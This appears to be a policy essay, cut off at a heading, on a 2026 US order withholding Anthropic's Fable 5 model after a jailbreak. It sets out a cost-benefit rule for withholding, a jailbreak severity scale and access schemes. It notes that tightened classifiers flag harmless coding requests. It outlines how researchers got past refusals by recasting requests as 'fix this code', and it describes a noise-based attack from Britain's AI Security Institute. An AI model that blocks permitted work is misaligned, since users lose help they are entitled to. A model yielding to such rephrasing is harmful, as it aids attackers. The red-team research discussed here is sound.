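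A provider can switch off a hosted model, but it can't take back the exploits the model has already written, the data intruders have stolen with its help, or the answers a rival laboratory has collected for distillation. When officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting therefore leaves them with more choices, because they can still release it later if the tests go well.

Some critics of the AI companies go further and fear that humanity could lose control of a very powerful model. Semafor's *View* compares AI to early aviation, which became safe over decades as people learned from crashes. These critics think AI is the first technology that is too dangerous to learn about in this way. Their fear would justify a great deal of caution about such a model, but the June order was a response to a different worry, cyberattacks. Those can do terrible damage, but people recover from them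 and learn from them.

Withholding, like release, is partly irreversible, because a foreign bank that loses access overnight may move to another supplier and never come back. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the harm from release being larger or harder to repair.

### Why leave the decision to a state?

A company might accept all of this and still release too early, because it receives the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm. Commey models a private developer as maximising its profit minus a fraction of the total harm. Suppose a release would earn the company 20 and cause 100 in harm, of which the company would bear a tenth. The company would gain 10, while the world would lose 80. The laboratory in Landolt and colleagues' paper does choose to wait, but they assume that it values the defender's welfare as its own, which a real company may not.

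Competition and investors add to the pressure. RUSI notes that AI companies have to keep showing value to shareholders, and Ferren expects that a stock market listing would make it harder for them to pay for defenders' access. Administration officials thought they saw this problem in June, when Anthropic did not seem to them to be taking the Fable 5 jailbreak seriously. One told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

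Anthropic's earlier conduct doesn't fit the argument well, and suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always decide what a developer does. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April without being told to, and had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. But a safety policy that depends on every developer showing the same restraint is fragile, since a less scrupulous competitor could release a similar model the next week.

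The last argument is that a government has to answer for harms that a company does not. If attackers shut down a power grid, the public will expect the government to restore it and will blame officials who knew of the danger and did nothing, whereas a company can lose at most what it owns. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) that risky models should come out only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

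Governments may also know things that developers do not. IAPS, a think tank that favours giving defenders early access, says in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers have limited insight into national security risks. An intelligence agency may know which flaws a hostile state is already exploiting, and a company testing its own model usually won't.

In June, officials spoke as though this responsibility left them no choice. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico "our hands were tied". Officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security problem. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks denied the order had anything to do with earlier disputes with Anthropic.

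Responsibility is a good reason to give a government the power to withhold a model, but it doesn't show that any particular use of that power is right. It is also a weaker reason if nobody can check what the government did. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, says in Gold (2026), *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that it is "certainly appropriate" for a government to recall dangerous AI models, provided it acts transparently and fairly. He thought the June order failed that test.

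### A rule for when withholding pays

These arguments can be combined into a simple rule. Withholding a model pays if

p·H·L > C·L + F

Here H is the harm that all dangerous users would do with the model each month, and p is the share of that harm the restriction prevents by keeping some of them out. L is the lead time, in months, before an equivalent model becomes available. C is the monthly loss to everyone else who can't use the model, and F is the one-time loss from customers and allies turning away. The left side is the harm the restriction prevents during the lead time, and the right side is the loss it causes.

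Rearranging the rule gives the shortest lead time for which withholding is worthwhile:

L > F / (p·H − C)

This works only if p·H is larger than C. Otherwise each month of withholding loses more than it saves, and no lead time is long enough to justify it.

Suppose p is 0.7, H is 10, C is 4 and F is 12. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each month, withholding prevents 7 units of harm and causes losses of 4, for a net gain of 3. It therefore takes four months to make up the one-off loss of 12. With a lead time of three months the government loses 3 units overall, and with six months it gains 6.

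| What changes | p | H | C | F | Break-even lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 4 months |
| More dangerous users get around the restriction | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 12 months |
| Most of them get around it | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 12 | Never pays |
| Trusted defenders keep their access | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 months |
| Twice the loss of customers and allies | 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 24 | 8 months |

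When p falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the necessary lead time triples, so a government that overestimates how many dangerous users it can keep out may withhold a model when doing so does more harm than good.

H should include only the extra harm that the model makes possible. If a criminal group could do the same damage with a model already on sale, withholding the new one would not prevent that damage. H should also include unlikely disasters. A 1% chance each month of an attack that does 1,000 units of harm adds 10 to H, which is as much as all the harm in the example. Much of the disagreement about withholding is probably about H, which is very hard to estimate.

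A government also has to decide whose losses to count. If it leaves out the hospitals and companies abroad that lose access to the model, C looks smaller and withholding looks better, even though their losses are just as real.

The rule understates the value of withholding in one respect. It counts no benefit after the lead time ends, but flaws that defenders fix before then stay fixed. The understatement is larger when defenders patch faster.

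### What the case depends on

The patching argument works only if defenders finish before attackers find another way to get the capability. Commey calculates the chance of this from how quickly each side moves. If defenders need about five months on average to put their protection in place and attackers need about a year to get a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the same head start succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would barely improve those odds.

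The restriction also has to delay attackers, not just defenders. Commey points out that a state agency may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital usually can't do any of these things. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding can leave defenders further behind than a release would have. It may still be worthwhile if it keeps the model from many less skilled criminals, who also lack these alternatives.

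Finally, the lead has to last long enough for defenders to use it. Ferren cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind America's. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges companies to strengthen their defences within the next few months. If both are right, the lead is long enough for a delay to be useful, but defenders would have little time to spare.

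Commey's results also favour a temporary delay over indefinite control. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, giving defenders a head start before public release was the best policy in 31% of cases, and indefinite control in 18%. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%, more often than any other policy. Commey warns that these shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Indefinite control did best when misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find a substitute, so a government that wants to withhold a model indefinitely needs evidence of both.

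## The case against withholding

Most opponents of the June order accept that AI models can cause harm. They say that a government that withholds a model takes a useful tool from the people who repair software, hurts its own industry, acquires a power it is likely to misuse, and sends customers to foreign competitors. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the rest.

Each argument against withholding should be tested on the assumption that the model was as dangerous as officials feared. The most alarming public claim came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the day before the order. According to the Hindustan Times, he said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. The claim is second-hand, but this test assumes it is true.

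### Defenders lose the model too

Someone has to find a flaw before repairing it, so defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws), thinks officials overlooked this in June. Anthropic showed her the research paper behind the order, and she described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they told the models to "fix this code" instead and then, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

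Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. She argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairs.

Supporters of the order can fairly reply that a script that tests a repair often triggers the flaw, so it can help an attacker break into a machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. A harmless request can therefore produce something useful to both attackers and defenders. But the researchers already knew about the flaws in their test, so on Moussouris's account the paper gives little evidence of whether Fable 5 would find serious new ones. Outsiders can't easily check her account, since she believed she was the only independent expert who had read the paper.

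Part of Moussouris's prediction came true. Fable 5 returned in July with tighter safeguards, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complained that it now handed some routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it was flagging more harmless requests. Moussouris thinks other American developers are under pressure to make their models just as cautious to avoid similar orders. If so, the June order will continue to hinder defenders long after Lutnick lifted it.

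Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, had a similar problem in July when an AI agent broke into its systems. Safeguards on frontier models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Companies had chosen those safeguards themselves, but a government ban would have shut out the same people. Defenders can sometimes find a substitute, though, which limits what they lose.

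Export controls have restricted defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on export controls among the United States and dozens of other countries, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or help victims during an attack. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. Governments can therefore write controls that exempt defenders, but they may not be able to do so in the few days before an emergency order.

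### The open letter of 14 June

Two days after the order, security specialists from the United States and allied countries published an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media counted 126 signatures soon afterwards, including at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Sandra McLeod, Zoom's head of security; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

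They asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Some doubted that regulation was the right approach at all. If there had to be rules, they wanted officials to base them on scientific evaluations, make them through a democratic process, enforce them fairly, giving developers time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety required.

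The signatories agreed that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that other models could do the same and that it was dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, complained that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are certainly in tension, because defenders lose little without Fable 5 if other models are nearly as good. If defenders lose a great deal, Fable 5 must be much better than the alternatives, and attackers would want it too.

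The signatories could answer that attackers have to get past Fable 5's safeguards and monitoring, while most defenders don't, so even a small advantage over other models helps defenders more. But this depends on the safeguards working, which is what the government doubted. Korman also pointed out that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos if the government lifted the order, because Project Glasswing was so exclusive. Withholding Mythos 5 therefore affected relatively few defenders, while withholding Fable 5 affected anyone who used it to check code.

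If Warner's claim is true, defenders need the model even more, because they have to find the holes in their systems before an enemy does. That is a strong reason not to switch it off for everyone, which is what happened in June. The Hindustan Times reported that even Britain's AI Security Institute lost access. But the claim would also make it much harder to justify selling the model to anonymous customers. The loss to defenders would then be an argument for giving them access, but no longer for releasing the model to the public.

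### The costs at home

The order affected the developer's own laboratory because so many of the people who build frontier models come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the engineers.

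That conclusion goes too far, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not cover them. Still, losing even a third of its researchers might leave a laboratory unable to work. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Hindustan Times that barring foreign nationals from the models would essentially stop all further AI research at the company. She took some comfort from this because it meant the policy could not last.

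Supporters of withholding can reply that a government doesn't have to cut off the developer's own foreign staff. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally left foreigners inside the United States out of its controls on emerging technology because of the cost to business. Lutnick restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks.

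A government worried about foreign staff could require a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may see what. Just Security notes that chipmakers and defence contractors have used such plans for decades. Most employees would need only a basic check, while the few who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards would face close scrutiny of their foreign ties. This would be far less disruptive than a ban, though still awkward for Chinese researchers. Existing licence exceptions do not cover them, so a laboratory would have to apply for a licence for each one and keep that person off the controlled work until it was granted. They are a large group, since 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degrees in China.

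The withdrawal also hurt customers. Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to overhaul a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after launch. A company halfway through a similar job could have switched to an older Claude model, but would have had to test its work again and might have got worse results. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, objects that customers had no warning or transition period, and that allied governments had no meaningful recourse.

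The administration recognized this danger to its own operations. In his national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the government made Anthropic disable a system on which allied governments depended.

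The episode also made American models harder to sell. The Atlantic Council warns developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. A foreign bank choosing a supplier for the next five years has to consider that risk, even though the June controls lasted only 18 days. Contracts lost for this reason add to the one-time loss F in the rule set out earlier, and interrupted work adds to the monthly loss C.

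Longer notice would reduce many of these losses, but it would also give attackers longer to use the model, so a government that believes it faces an emergency can't offer much. If Mythos really can break into classified systems within hours, commercial benefits such as helping Stripe rewrite its code faster are a poor reason to leave it on sale. The loss of researchers would still matter, because the developer may need some of them to repair the safeguards.

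### A power that invites abuse

The R Street Institute worries less about the order's effect on Anthropic than about how later governments might use the precedent. Any administration could now use the same power against any laboratory it found inconvenient, without showing that the laboratory's model had caused harm. The government has published no criteria for what makes a model too dangerous, so a company has no way to prove that its model is acceptable.

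Some of what happened in June looks like favouritism. The government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the R Street Institute says the same jailbreak worked on it. The complaint came from Amazon, and CEPA notes that Fable 5 was gone within 24 hours. Amazon's motive is unclear, because it competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and so stood to lose from the shutdown. The day after the order, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted on social media that he had "kicked Anthropic out" of the Pentagon three months earlier. The Hindustan Times reported that, around the same time, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its reports. Those reports might have helped outsiders judge whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

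None of this proves officials acted out of spite, and their later request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 suggests they had other concerns. But the objection doesn't depend on their motives. A company that can't tell why the government punished its rival has good reason to keep officials happy in ways unrelated to safety, such as dropping a lawsuit or accepting a military contract it would otherwise refuse.

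A developer whose model is withheld may decide to say less about its models. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* offers one interpretation in which the government punished Anthropic for warning it about the dangers of the company's own models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, also blamed Anthropic's warnings for the order, though with less sympathy. "One reaps what one sows," he wrote. If other developers conclude that they will be punished for candour, officials will learn less about dangerous abilities and will find it harder to withhold the right models.

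The usual reply is that governments already have powers to recall dangerous products, and that abuse should be addressed with better rules. Some of the administration's critics accept this. Senator Warner questioned whether hostility to Anthropic lay behind the order, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that he said export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted. He wanted Congress to create a legal process for testing and approving such models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mainly criticizes the administration's volatility, which it says undercuts global safety and governance.

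The fear of abuse is more serious if the model is as dangerous as Warner said. Officials would have more reason to act fast on secret evidence, and the public would find it harder to tell an emergency from a pretext. But a government that had watched a model break into its classified systems would almost certainly act, with or without a clear legal power, so opponents who would deny it that power are likely to end up with another improvised order. They have a much better case for writing the limits into law before the next emergency.

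### Helping rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that withholding strengthens the countries it is meant to hold back. Once foreign buyers have seen access end suddenly, they look for a model that nobody else can switch off. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and the most readily available ones are Chinese. Chinese developers then gain users and influence that American companies lose. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* adds that these losses tend to last, because developers use feedback from users to improve their models and other firms build products around the most popular ones.

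Graylin and Rosenwasser offer some evidence from the days after the order. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". But such models take more than a few days to train, so the order gave these developers a sales pitch for models they must have been preparing already.

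The usage figures have the same weakness. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. But the Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese laboratories already had more than 45% of weekly traffic by April, two months before the order. It thinks they win mainly on price. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens (small pieces of text) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. A customer who pays 14 times as much presumably wants both better answers and a reliable supply. The June order gave customers less reason to expect a reliable supply, but it can't explain most of a trend that began long before it.

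Customers who switch may also become easier to attack. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 federal evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to fall under an attacker's control. An open-weight model from OpenAI resisted such takeovers at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so open weights were not the cause.

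The Manhattan Institute therefore wants American laboratories to publish more open-weight models. The laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese competitors. The Institute proposes requiring them, in return, to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. At present they release such models when it suits them, so other companies can't plan around the releases.

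This proposal would still allow the most dangerous models to be withheld, because each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before publication. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish.

Supporters of withholding can also argue that selling a model abroad helps rivals. Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, the hosted access that wins foreign customers also helps a Chinese company compete for them. Moussouris replies that Chinese laboratories carried on with GPT-5.5 and other strong models while Fable 5 was unavailable. To slow them down, the government would probably have to restrict every leading American model, which would increase the losses to defenders and customers.

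The argument about rivals is weakest when the withheld model is far ahead of the rest. If only Mythos can break into classified systems in hours, a foreign customer who moves to GLM-5.2 costs Anthropic a sale but does not get that ability. The American Conservative accepts restrictions on capabilities with clear military uses and on adversary governments. The argument is much stronger if a Chinese laboratory is about to match Mythos, because withholding would delay the danger only briefly, while American companies might never win back the customers they lost.

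## The case for selective access under fixed rules

Some people would let the government block or delay a model, but only under published criteria, for a limited time, and without cutting off those who defend computer systems. Anthropic took this position on the evening it switched its models off, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not follow those principles. In the earlier rule for when withholding is worthwhile, access for defenders reduces the monthly loss C, and predictable treatment reduces F, the loss of customers and allies.

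### A legal power to block

Anthropic's chief executive had called for such a law two days before the order. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

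The company published the details the same day in its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of it. A government agency would then look for four violations:

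- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could respond with fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options and suggests limits on them. Lawmakers could require the agency to win a lawsuit before it imposes any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to go to court and point to a listed violation to keep the June order in force.

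Under these limits, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, which is hard to accept. If the NSA learned that a hostile group was about to use a model that the evaluator had called safe, the agency could do nothing, because there would be no violation. This protects companies from officials' whims, but it also prevents the agency from acting on secret knowledge, which is one of the best reasons to involve a government. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting the agency show classified evidence to the evaluator or the judge.

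Anthropic has an interest in this framework. It had filed for a stock market listing at the start of June, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026). Investors would like a rule that stops officials from withdrawing the company's main product overnight. Its competitors would also have to pay for the kind of tests Anthropic already runs. But the framework would expose Anthropic's models to the same blocking power, with civil penalties that grow with its revenue.

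Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree that outsiders should check frontier models, but only Anthropic's scheme clearly lets someone refuse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), suggests an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would accept private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the authority to act when they fail.

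### Staged release and paired versions

In a staged release, the developer first gives the full model to organisations that it or the government has checked, and they find and repair flaws before the public gets the model. Project Glasswing began this way, and the 30-day review in the June executive order allows for it. Access could leak from any new partner, so Anthropic's framework would require anyone who uses a model with reduced safeguards to protect it in proportion to the harm it could do.

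A developer can also sell a weaker version to the public and give vetted users the full one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Much of the difference between the two comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. These include prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should block, and benign ones, such as debugging or installing patches, which they should allow. Another group is low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. These often get through, but the classifiers block a large share of them as a precaution.

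The remaining group, high-risk dual use, is the main reason for having two versions. It includes exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Because a bank's security team and a criminal might send the same request, Anthropic expects to block such requests in Fable 5 until it can better identify trustworthy users.

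### Responses short of a shutdown

Staged release doesn't settle what to do when a problem appears after launch. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) calls for Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI, so that officials don't have to rely on export law. He recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came after a 24-hour scramble. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had validated the findings. Rasser argues that even if they were sound, the government had no trusted way to check them and choose a proportionate remedy.

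*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how such a process could work. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one and its variants, test them on other companies' models and rate the danger. For a minor jailbreak, the developer would patch the fault. For more serious ones, it would make broader changes to its safeguards or restrict the model to people whose identity it had verified. Cutting off public access would be the last step. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their systems, which would protect them whichever model an attacker used.

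Officials need a graded response because jailbreaks are common. CNAS notes that in January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack. It adds random noise to a batch of forbidden requests until some get through, then gradually removes the noise while improving the text that helps them through. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

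### Rating a jailbreak

Officials and developers need to agree on how severe a jailbreak is to choose a proportionate response. They can already rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says the industry took two decades to learn that it needs a standard way to describe severity. Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria.

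| Respect | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools give an attacker the same result | The model does expert-level work with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
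| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. To score it, the assessor asks whether an attacker could get the same result elsewhere, using a scanner, a public exploit or another AI model. How easily the attacker could learn the jailbreak is a separate factor, called discoverability. Even a jailbreak that everyone knows is CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when nothing else could, would have scored higher, but every scanner now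 detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

Comparing models with each other can understate the risk, though. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and someone jailbreaks both. Each company can say that the other's model gives attackers the same help, so both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers are better off than if neither model were on sale.

The wording of Representative Jay Obernolte's July bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would avoid this. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). Fable 5 would therefore not qualify for this exception just because GPT-5.5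 gives the same answer. The bill's wording suits a rule for the whole industry, but Anthropic's test is more useful for deciding whether to withhold one model, since taking away Fable 5 achieves little if attackers can switch to GPT-5.5.

### The June jailbreak under such a scheme

If this process had existed when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, they would have reported the jailbreak to CAISI and the NSA, whose staff would have reproduced it and then given the same code to other models. Anthropic ran that comparison after the order and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its lightweight Haiku 4.5.

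If officials got the same results, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. They would then look for reasons to raise the rating, but would probably find none, because the flaws in the test were minor and already known, and Anthropic could fix the jailbreak fairly quickly. At most they would ask for a patch, and Fable 5 would stay on sale. Anthropic did train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, so for a CJS-0 jailbreak even the patch may have done more harm than good.

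The comparison shows only what the jailbreak did with one set of code, not what it could do with harder code. If the flaws are easy to find, weak models will find them too, and a dangerous jailbreak will look harmless. Officials should also try the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found those as well, the capability gain would be high, and the government would have a good case for restricting the model until Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. That may well be true, but under such a scheme someone other than the company would have to confirm it. Anthropic does not say in the draft scale who would decide the score.

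### Access guarantees between states

Better rules in Washington would not by themselves give other countries any say. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, as the first layer of a strategy that also includes open-weight models and better basic security. A useful guarantee would probably have to specify which users keep access in an emergency, such as power grid operators, and how much notice everyone else gets. Rasser would add mutual recognition among allies, presumably so that one country's review of a model could count in another.

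The later treatment of Mythos 5 shows how hard such a guarantee would be to write. A promise not to impose export controls would not have helped foreign organisations after 30 June, when only Anthropic's own commitment kept the model from them. The guarantee would also have to cover private understandings between the government and developers, which allies can't see. And the United States might break its promise in an emergency, when allies would need it most.

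### Large companies and small defenders

Vetting may favour large companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage, and that only a few models might get through. The article was published by DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act exempt small developers to protect them. The Act requires an assessment by a licensed outside verifier only if a developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent over $10 billion on AI in the past three years. This keeps the burden off start-ups, but a small company's model could be dangerous too.

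Rasser replies that the June order was an example of capture, because officials acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product. He is right that published rules would probably be less open to capture than private phone calls. But Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would help decide how the government treats their competitors. Anthropic suggests that the government assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that no company can choose a lenient one. It would be sensible to handle severity ratings the same way.

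Small defenders have a stronger complaint, because vetting tends to select organisations with security staff and careful procedures, which are already among the best defended. A rural hospital can meet few such requirements and may need the help more. It can still benefit from Mythos 5 without running it, because it receives the patches when a large software company uses the model to repair its products. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends strengthening the software that the internet runs on, which would help in the same way.

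But patches don't fix a badly configured network or an old machine that nobody updates. The hospital could use the public version, Fable 5, for some of this. Anthropic intends it to help with installing patches and investigating attacks, though its cautious classifiers will sometimes block these requests. Governments could also vet security contractors that each look after many hospitals. Unless they do something like this, selective access will mostly help organisations that were already fairly safe.

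### Whether rules can keep up

Models change faster than laws do. Amodei admits that AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most serious risks, and someone could say the same of his proposal in two years. The usual answer is to put the procedure in the law and let officials revise the tests. Under Anthropic's proposal, at least once a year the agency would review which developers the rules cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The CJS scale stays partly current because assessors compare each jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

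Thresholds based on computing power are a bigger problem. Anthropic expects that developers may need less computation to train dangerous models over time, so the threshold may have to fall. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and no change can take effect until 180 days after they publish it. Mythos Preview's successor came only about two months after it. Testing what a model can do would be harder than counting the computation used to train it, but would be less likely to miss a small, dangerous model.

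Congress would also have to pass a law. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, argues that only Congress can set up mandatory vetting, and notes that Congress has held dozens of hearings on AI without doing so. Until a law passes, CAISI and the NSA could probably start collecting and reproducing jailbreaks, and developers could probably agree on a severity scale, though no one would have the legal power to act on the results.

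## The argument that any country would do the same

Published rules restrain a government only while it is willing to follow them, and some people doubt that any government would be willing with a large enough advantage at stake. On this view, the United States did in June 2026 what any other country would have done with the same model. The argument has three premises:

1. **Threat:** a state with a decisive capability sees its rivals' use of that capability as a threat.
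2. **Command:** the state can make its developers obey.
3. **Gain:** the state gains more by keeping the model than by selling access to it.

A capability is decisive here if it gives its holder a large advantage over anyone who lacks it, such as the ability to break into most of a rival's computer networks. If the premises were true of every country that might build such a model, each country would withhold it. The premises about threat and command are fairly well supported for the United States and China. The premise about gain is much weaker, because it depends on who else has an equivalent model and whether they are selling it.

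### Threat and command

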